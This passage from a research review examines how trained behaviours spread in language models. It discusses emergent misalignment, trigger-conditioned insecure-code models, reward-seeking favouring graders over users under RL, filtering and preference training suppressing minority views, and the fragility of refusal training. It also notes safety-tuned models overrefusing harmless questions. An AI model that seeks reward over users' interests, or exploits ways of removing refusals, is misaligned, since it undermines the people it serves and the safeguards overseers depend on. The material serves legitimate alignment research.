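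Zhang and colleagues also found that the new behaviour spreads unevenly, in a partly predictable pattern. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read each test question. These activations predicted how well aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be after fine-tuning. Activations from the base model were also predictive, so pretraining had apparently already determined much of where the new behaviour would spread. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in overlapping directions.

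Researchers disagree about how to describe what spreads. One group compared a model's activations under instructions to be evil and to be kind, and called the difference a "persona vector". They found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such directions, which could account for the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model like a person. It proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalization from training data, by measuring how similar the fine-tuning examples and the test questions are in the base model's representations. If they are already similar there, the spread should be expected, even if people would sort the examples and questions into different topics. Both accounts look for the cause in something the model learned before fine-tuning, so they are easier to reconcile than their different terms suggest.

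### When the behaviour stays put

The easiest way to keep a narrow behaviour from spreading is to include examples of what the model should do in other contexts. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code when it wasn't. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A general change in its character would have raised the training loss by making the secure examples harder to predict.

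The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues fit the same explanation. Their data also included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The resulting models continued to refuse such requests and did not respond to similar-looking triggers. In both cases, the extra examples meant that the model had to learn the condition as well as the behaviour.

Other results raise doubts about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it through narrow fine-tuning, then trained the models on good answers to see how quickly the misalignment would disappear. The models seemed to recover after a handful of examples, but most of that recovery depended on a difference in response length between the two datasets. After the experimenters made the lengths comparable without changing the meaning, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and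 aligned behaviour. A few examples can therefore appear to change a model's values when they have mostly changed a superficial habit.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment shifted substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or cut-offs. A model that has become generally less capable may also give strange answers that a judge counts as malicious. The benchmark pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one and reports changes in capability, coherence and refusal as well as in eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. These controls are important for small effects. It would be hard to attribute all of the original result to measurement problems, though, because models given the same amount of fine-tuning on secure code showed no comparable change.

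### Reinforcement learning on varied tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A trait that the scores never mention can spread because it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. If *z* is the strength of a trait in an answer, and *w* is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability, then the average level of the trait changes by

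ΔT = Cov(w, z),

the covariance between the two. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering, and a training step makes those answers 20% more likely on average. The share of flattering answers then rises to 12%, even if the grader cares only about accuracy. In simulations that all used the same reward function, traits became more common when they were correlated with the quality the grader rewarded and less common when the correlation was negative.

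This makes it important to train on a variety of tasks. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 scored attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times, and so can a strategy that works on every task. If the attempts are spread evenly over ten tasks, each trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded up to 1,000 times.

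Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) turns this reasoning into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks down changes in how often a trait occurs into the training pressures that cause them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to achieve. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the decomposition on real models, but even a correct decomposition doesn't establish that reward-seeking will prevail in any particular training run.

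*Physics of RL*, a post on an online forum, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start of training, it dominates by the end if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs, and this relationship is roughly a power law. In the toy model, a rare behaviour can become the default without anyone adding examples of it, as long as the model occasionally produces it and it is rewarded across a wide enough range of tasks.

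The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader's preferences conflicted with those of some other authority, such as its users. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. One model trained with one recipe can't settle whether the variety of training tasks matters. A direct test would train otherwise identical models, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same number of scored attempts.

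The same kind of spread can be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. They report broad improvements on alignment tests outside the training data. OpenAI has not released details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own version with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). After 100 training steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B did better in subject areas that the training had left out and more often resisted instructions to adopt a harmful persona. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic examples weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that the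 models had less room to improve.

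## Which minority opinions and norms survive training?

A minority opinion usually appears in training data far more often than a fact like the minor chemist's birthplace. If one person in ten holds a view about taxes, the web contains many statements of it, probably enough to put it far above the threshold frequency for any large model. Pretraining also tends to keep the view in proportion, because log-loss pushes a model towards calibration. If 10% of the writers who discuss a question take one side, a model that gives that side a probability of 10% has an expected log-loss of 0.47 bits for the choice, compared with 0.68 bits for a model that gives it 1%.

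Minority views are therefore at greater risk before and after pretraining than during it. Developers first filter the text, which changes what share of it expresses each view. Post-training then replaces log-loss on ordinary text with other goals, some of which favour giving the majority's answer every time.

### Whose text filters remove

Before training, developers usually discard web pages that look like spam, pornography or abuse, and many also discard pages that a program scores as low in quality. C4, a widely used corpus of web text, excludes every page that contained a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The paper used a statistical model trained on tweets to identify the dialects.

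The list removed about 8% of all documents, so African American English lost a little over a third of its share. Based on the exponents Gu and colleagues measured, a model would have to be 1.4 to 1.5 times larger to make up for that loss on an isolated fact found only in African American English documents. The bigger problem is probably that the web has so little of this text to begin with. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 open corpora and found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in any of them. Even that is probably an overestimate, because three native speakers who checked samples from C4 recognised features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out. They judged 51% of the texts that did have such features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Many of these read like machine output,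 and some were corporate social media posts.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream White English. C4's blocklist partly worked as intended, because it reduced the proportion of stereotyped and offensive texts in the dataset.

Quality filters depend on a judgement about whose writing is good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that many of them use Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text, and tested one such filter on high school newspapers. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a review of filter audits, the filter used for GPT-3 favoured text from larger, wealthier and more urban schools. The review also covers *AboutMe* (2024), which ran ten filters on website owners' descriptions of themselves and found that removal rates varied with topic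 and region. Newer filters score documents for educational value, but *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raised those scores by rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia. *SLAyiNG* (2025) suggests that quality filters may do more damage to queer slang than toxicity filters do.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs after release. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the sexual word list was the main source of the disparity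 among the filters. All three guardrails showed the same gaps, so even when text passes the filters, a guardrail may still block similar text that a model generates.

Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers chose these 500 to include many on which the systems disagreed, so the figure isn't a general error rate. The percentages for each group also don't show how often filters remove such text from the web as a whole, because every sentence compared had already triggered a filter.

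These audits measured dialects, topics and mentions of identity. Views expressed mostly in those dialects or on low-scoring sites will presumably also make up a smaller share of the training data, but the audits did not measure how much smaller.

### Opinion surveys of base and post-trained models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues turned surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into about 1,500 multiple-choice questions and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread among Americans. Base models came closer to the public as a whole than models tuned on human feedback did. The tuned models leaned left and reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over.

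Later studies disagreed about how well models could stand in for survey respondents. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that these studies had mixed up two tasks. A model can answer many times as an individual, producing a distribution of answers, or it can directly estimate what share of people would choose each option. They gave both tasks to three base models and their post-trained versions, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. For the first task, the models answered in their own words as a member of the public or of one of six groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories.

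Grief-Albert and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. When the models answered as individuals, the average error was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained models. When asked for the percentages, the post-trained models usually did better than the base models. The largest one had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for its base version, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.14. A post-trained model can therefore report fairly accurately, when asked, how many people hold a minority view, while rarely expressing that view itself.

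Base models do not reproduce public opinion accurately, though. They had a lower error than an even spread of answers over the options, which gives 0.27, in only about half of the comparisons. They did much better on a measure that penalises distant answers more than near misses. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them, which suggests that post-trained models were reproducing stereotypes of the groups.

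The pattern extends beyond opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models nearly always did worse than their base versions. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater certainty can't fully explain the result, because the answer a model rated most likely also matched people's choices less often after post-training. That wouldn't happen if the model had only become surer of the same answer.

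### Where the spread goes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, followed by preference training, in which it learns to favour the answers that raters liked better. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found that most of the loss of minority views can occur before preference training, although many accounts blame that stage. The study used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions. Each model read a roughly 60-word description of a real respondent and answered six of the questions as that person. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real ones, so a value of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as the respondents' did.

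The table follows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through an openly documented course of post-training called Tulu 3.

| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the spread and opened a gap between Western countries and the rest, which included Nigeria, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Preference training restored a little of the spread. The absolute numbers need careful interpretation because Ziaei had the models give their single most likely answer each time. Even an ideal predictor that gave only its most likely answer from such short descriptions would keep only about 0.31 of the spread. At every stage in the table, the model was also less accurate than a program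 that always gives each question's most common answer, so the base model's excess spread isn't a sign of insight. But neither point explains why the spread shrank so much more outside the West.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of one base model, Olmo 3 7B, that were trained in different ways. It measures diversity by how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The "Think" version learned from 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The "Instruct" version, whose examples came from more sources, was 38% less diverse than the base model after the same stage and lost another 23 percentage points in preference training. On prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78%. Versions that skipped both stages and used only reinforcement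 learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

The order of training complicates the comparison, because the Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised stage and regained some of what that stage had lost. Still, the results suggest the breadth of the examples matters as much as the method. Supervised fine-tuning also uses log-loss, so it tends to reproduce the mixture of views in its examples. If two teacher models supply all the examples, the model learns the range of views those two teachers express. By contrast, preference training can shrink a minority view even when the raters represent the population perfectly.

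### How preference training enlarges a majority

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the share *p* of raters who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

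If 55% of raters prefer A and 45% prefer B, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20.

Training then looks for a policy π, meaning a probability for every possible answer, that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the model it started with. It maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π_base),

where β is the inverse temperature. A larger β weakens the penalty for straying. Writing out the KL divergence, here with natural logarithms, and gathering the terms turns this expression into

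(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π‖π*), with π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

*Z* is the sum that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses this formula to explain why small differences in reward can have large effects.

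For two answers, the odds of A over B after training are

(odds in the base model) × exp(β × reward gap) = (odds in the base model) × (p / (1 − p))^β.

Suppose the base model gives both answers equally often and raters split 55 to 45. At β = 10, the odds in favour of the majority answer become (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives that answer 88% of the time. At β = 20, it does so 98% of the time. Even if the base model had chosen the minority answer 80% of the time, the majority answer would still reach 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20.

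| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the same result as a proposition, that the trained probability of an answer is proportional to π_base(y) × p^β. Their β is the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation used here. They report that developers typically set this weight between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. The proposition also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

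If a model drops a view with a 45% share, log-loss penalises it heavily each time the view appears. When training instead maximises reward with a KL penalty, the reward term favours the highest-scoring answer even if another scores only slightly lower, and only the KL penalty stops the model from dropping the other answer.

The calculation assumes that a single reward model is trained on all raters' preferences, that it learns their split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training often stops well short of the optimum. Answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, any of which may affect the reward more than the opinion does. This may be why preference training did not narrow the Tulu models further. If the preference comparisons hardly touched on the survey's questions, they contained no consistent majority for training to enlarge.

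### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the minority back

Software that samples from a model usually has a temperature setting *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. In the two-answer case, the odds after training are (55/45)¹⁰, so a temperature of 10 would restore the original odds of 55 to 45.

In an answer of many tokens, a temperature high enough to bring back a minority opinion also brings back misspellings and nonsense, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Slocum and colleagues show a two-sentence story from a DPO-trained model that turned into fragments of code at a temperature of only 1.4. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their post-trained models at 1.5, and the replies still shared far more wording with one another than the base models' replies did.

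In other cases a higher temperature has almost no effect. Ziaei fine-tuned the Tulu model further on survey answers and then raised the temperature from 0 to 1. Fewer than 4% of its answers changed, and the spread went from 0.50 to 0.51. If training has made the majority answer nearly certain, it stays nearly certain at moderate temperatures.

### From a new default to a view the model can't voice

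A model that gives the majority view by default might still argue the other side when told to. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training leaves that ability intact. Their questions are based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of every dimension, for 12 runs per model. They held back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

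GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all went through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini also went through DPO and Llama 3.1 through RLHF. At many points in each run, the researchers asked the test questions with no guidance and recorded which side the model took. They also described each end of the dimension in turn and told the model to decide by that principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

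The models' default answers changed first. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. This happened for both ends of all six dimensions, even where the model had originally leaned the other way, and it carried over to work and family. The change also appeared in answers the models wrote in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. In some RLHF runs, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate disagreement among raters.

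Steerability fell more gradually. The models could at first take either side on request, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever principle the prompt described. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of steps. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened this ability too.

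Dierking and colleagues changed the task to test whether the models were refusing to voice the other view or were unable to. They described one end of a dimension and asked only which of the two actions expressed it. Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the right action but didn't choose it when told to, which looks more like refusal. Most of the loss in steerability therefore coincided with a failure to recognise the other view.

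The models may still have known what collectivism is. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both descriptions to the right actions. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the time, but Llama 3.1 ended close to zero. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was giving the trained answer whatever the description said. It may have still known both principles but no longer used them to choose.

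The final experiment fits this reading. Dierking and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models on recognition questions with correct answers for both ends. On test questions, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the models had lost the underlying concepts. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the gain may be simple transfer between them. The researchers don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

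In these experiments, a view stopped being the model's default almost at once. It then became unavailable when the model had to choose between fixed options, and later became harder to elicit in free text, though it probably remained stored in the weights throughout. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas commercial models train on many goals at once. The experiments therefore show what sustained pressure in one direction can do, but not how far this has gone in any released model.

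### Is the narrowing a fault?

Some of the narrowing in post-training is intended. A base model trained on the whole web also reproduces its errors and abuse, which users want removed. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers to tasks with checkable solutions, they found that part of the lost diversity was the loss of wrong answers. Removing errors accounted for 62% of the decline on a set of programming problems, but only 17% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, diversity fell by 63%, but a judge model rated the post-trained stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

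Raters can also disagree because of random error. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and earlier work attributes much of that to such error. When error causes the disagreement, amplifying the majority preference makes the result more reliable, as taking a vote among careless judges does.

Moral questions are harder to classify. Ziaei's study included a ten-point item on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o and the survey-tuned Tulu model answered "never" for every respondent in every country, while the actual average in Kenya was 3.4. The models failed to simulate Kenyan opinion accurately, but most developers would consider the same answer a success in an assistant that gives advice.

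Critics reply that training on pooled preferences can't distinguish errors from legitimate minority views. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of raters who prefer direct answers by 60% to 40%. A model trained on their pooled judgements becomes direct with everyone, and someone in the minority on several such traits gets a model that suits them badly on all of them. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that losing minority views hurts everyone, because unusual perspectives are a source of new ideas and warnings about unlikely events. In an experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a love story about a nurse and by default wrote about a female nurse in a relationship with a man.

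Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for legitimate disagreement in Malaysia. A Malaysian might reasonably date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers wrote 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian websites and generated three responses to each. Three of the 20 participants judged whether each response was acceptable. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more raters. A procedure that keeps only one response per prompt would discard the other acceptable ones.

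The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural outlooks than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of distinct outlooks, since some of them appeal to local or cultural considerations. The count does establish that many answers are acceptable, at least to these 20 people.

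RLHF would also give two equally supported answers equal rewards and preserve their original proportions, so it is less crude than picking a winner. But it amplifies modest differences in support. Across the Malaysian prompts, raters approved the response in the second position 69% of the time and the one in the third position 60%. If they judged each response independently and ties were split evenly, these rates would imply a 54 to 46 preference. At β = 10, RLHF would turn that into 84 to 16, even though most raters found both responses acceptable.

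The choice of raters can matter even more. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians favoured continued privileges for Bumiputera, a legal category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% favoured equal treatment. With raters drawn from the whole sample, training at β = 10 would widen this split to about 55 to 45. But 73% of the Malay respondents supported the privileges, so using only Malay raters would push the same model above 99.9% in favour.

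The strongest arguments for narrowing the range of views a model expresses concern its default answers. When a user gives no hint of their views, a widely accepted answer is a sensible choice. These arguments do not require the model to lose the ability to present another reasonable view when asked, and the recovery in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggests that developers can keep that ability without giving up the default. Losing it is therefore much easier to call a fault than having a narrow default. A narrow default can still do harm, since millions of people may see the same answer and later models may train on it.

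### Remedies

One group of remedies sets a target for how often each view should appear. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on the percentages from Pew surveys instead of single correct answers. On questions it had not trained on, the average distance from the real distribution fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the sampling temperature for the whole survey reduced it only to 0.17. The improvement carried over only to related topics, and a model trained in a similar way on a game-show dataset lost some of its creative writing ability.

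Whether minority opinions survive depends partly on the training signal. Ziaei rewarded a model for each answer in proportion to how many people in a given country had given it. This reward is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer, rather than when it matches the distribution, and the spread of answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

Dierking and colleagues add a target to RLHF itself. The developer specifies a distribution *q* over perspectives, and training pays a second penalty, with weight 1/η, when the model's mix of perspectives differs from *q*. They proved that the best policy changes only how often each perspective appears and leaves the mix of answers within each one alone. The share of a perspective *s* becomes proportional to

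p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = β/(β + η)

and p_RLHF(*s*) is the share that ordinary RLHF would give it. In the 55 to 45 example at β = 10, ordinary training gives the majority view 88%. With a target of 55 to 45, η = 10 lowers that to 75%, and η = 1 lowers it to 59%. If η stays at 1, the majority's share never exceeds 60%, however large β becomes.

A judge model identifies which prompts raise the issue and rates where each answer stands on it, and the penalty applies to the pooled results. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, training pushed answers to the rewarded end of one cultural dimension while moving them closer to the target on another. The method depends on the judge, and someone has to choose the target. Public opinion would be a poor target for questions that have a right answer.

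Slocum and colleagues change the objective without setting a target. The KL penalty does two jobs at once: it keeps the model's answers close to what the base model would produce, and it rewards variety. They give the two jobs separate weights. If *c* is the weight on closeness and *h* the weight on variety, the best policy is proportional to

π_base(y)^(c/h) × p^(1/h).

Ordinary training is the special case where both weights equal 1/β. Raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority's share in the example from 88% to 73%, and at *h* = 1 it matches the raters' 55%. Raising *h* works like raising the temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens, so it damages fluency much less. Quality still dropped at high values of *h*, so intermediate settings gave the best results. Raising *h* also protects every kind of disagreement, including disagreement caused by carelessness, and it weakens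 the base model's influence. With *c* = 0.1 and *h* = 1, an answer that the base model gave four times as often as another starts with an advantage of only 15%.

Personalization replaces a single mix with what the model learns about each user's wants. Gârbacea describes several methods, including a small adapter for each user, reward models with a personal component, and notes about the user in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalized models on one benchmark. The risks include filter bubbles, manipulation, and models that hold people to their past opinions. The proposed answer is to personalize only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

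A short description of a person may not be enough to predict their responses. Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and other details to the prompt, and this made almost no difference to how well models predicted individual responses. Notes in the prompt also work only if the model can still act on them. A model like the one Dierking and colleagues produced would recommend the individualist option even when told that a user puts family obligations first, so it would need recognition training before personalization.

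## Why are refusals learned from few examples and lost so easily?

A few hundred examples can teach a language model to refuse many harmful requests. But further training on something harmless, such as school mathematics, may make the model comply with many of those requests again. A simple explanation for both effects could be that refusal training changes very little in the model. A more ambitious explanation, based on compression, is that further training may pull the model back towards its pretraining behaviour because the pretraining data vastly outweigh the safety data.

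### A few hundred refusals

In 2023, many open models had learned to follow instructions from datasets with few refusals, and they followed harmful instructions too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 general ones, pairing the harmful ones with safe replies written by GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. They trained adapters on these mixtures for three base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Without the added examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harm scores assigned by a separate model began to fall with only 100 safety examples and were much lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. General benchmark scores hardly changed, but 2,000 examples made the model overcautious about more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded alarming.

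Newer models also learn to refuse from modest datasets, but how much they learn depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety. They trained one version of each model to imitate example replies, a second to imitate replies that first reasoned about whether the request was safe, and a third on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table shows how often each version complied with 420 harmful requests, some disguised.

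| Model | Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The preference versions used a different set of 11,179 training prompts, so the method may not fully explain their low scores. Plain imitation helped much less against a harder set of 2,000 disguised requests, where Llama's rate fell only from 55.5% to 47.8%.

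### What the base model already has

Five hundred examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse if it can already distinguish harmful content and only has to connect it to a standard reply. So few examples could hardly teach it what harm is. Bianchi and colleagues found evidence of this existing ability in their model without safety data. It usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it argued for the same claim when told to.

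The model has also mostly learned how to word a refusal before refusal training begins. Ordinary text contains plenty of apologies and polite refusals, so a base model can probably finish a reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but I can't". Log-loss on the later words is then already low, and the model mostly has to learn to produce the first few. Qi and colleagues found that safety training does mainly change the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply.

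A model trained on a few examples of refusal can learn to refuse something narrower than harmful requests in general. Bianchi and colleagues wrote their safety examples as instructions ("Write a guide to…"). When they trained the model on the original questions instead ("How do I…?"), it complied more often with harmful instructions, because it had learned to refuse partly based on how a request was phrased.

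### Where refusal sits in the network

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention weights, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which process each token's vector separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of the weights of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and checked whether this transferred the refusals.

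Zong and colleagues used harmful prompts that the first model refused and the second answered. In one pair of models, copying the first model's MLP weights into the second made it refuse 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights made it refuse only 5, 2 and 10. The MLP weights also mattered more in the second pair. The researchers then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. They ran this search six times, on models with 28 or 32 layers, and it selected layers 8 to 11 first every time. Thirty prompts are too few to establish small differences, but the same block would be very unlikely to come first in all six searches by chance.

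Adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks evidently work in combination. Still, refusal seems fairly compact. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction in a model's activations strongly controlled refusal in each model they studied, and that adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests.

Nguyen and colleagues seem to place refusal much later in the network. They copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, one layer at a time, and found the largest effects on refusal in the late layers. The two results may be compatible, because activations at a late layer include the results of what earlier layers computed. Copying them can therefore have a large effect even if earlier layers determined the refusal. Middle layers may connect harm to refusal, and later layers may then produce the wording.

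The training method affects how a model computes refusals as well as the results. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the later-middle layers after plain imitation or preference training, but built up gradually after training with reasoning. In the Gemma version trained with reasoning, strengthening the signal in the layers where it was largest cut harmful compliance by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points in the layers with the largest effect on the final reply. This suggests that the model often represented harm too weakly, rather than failing to act on it. The measurements are somewhat noisy, though. Between two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, its responses to 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

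### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why refusals are fragile. A fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further, which the paper calls elasticity. The paper treats pretraining and safety training as the joint compression of a very large dataset and a small one.

They represent a dataset as a tree that branches at each token. Each reply is a path from the root, and each branch is labelled with the probability that replies take it. A model can store only the top *d* levels, where *d* is greater for larger models. It uses the best possible code for the paths within those levels and encodes longer replies in pieces.

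For several datasets together, the tree holds their average, weighted by size:

p(x) = Σ |Dᵢ| pᵢ(x) / Σ |Dᵢ|,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset *i* and pᵢ(x) is the probability of path *x* in it. Apart from a scaling factor, the average code length for a reply from dataset *i* is then

Lᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(x) log₂ p(x).

Ji and colleagues state a theorem about a model that is trained on pretraining data, then on safety data, then on a small amount of further data. As the amount of further data grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse. If the pretraining data is *k* times the size of the safety data, the fit to the safety data gets worse about *k* times as fast. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 150 million tokens of safety data, *k* would be 100,000. Further training that has no noticeable effect on the model's general writing could then remove its refusals.

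They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the softer spring stretches more. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and a dataset plays the part of stretch:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ.

The product is the same for both datasets, so the smaller one undergoes the larger change.

### What survives of the theorem

The factor of *k* is right, but the two fits can't both get worse at that rate. Before D₃ arrives, the weighted average is the best single code for D₁ and D₂ together. At a minimum, a small step in any direction leaves the total almost unchanged, so a loss on one dataset must be balanced by a gain on the other:

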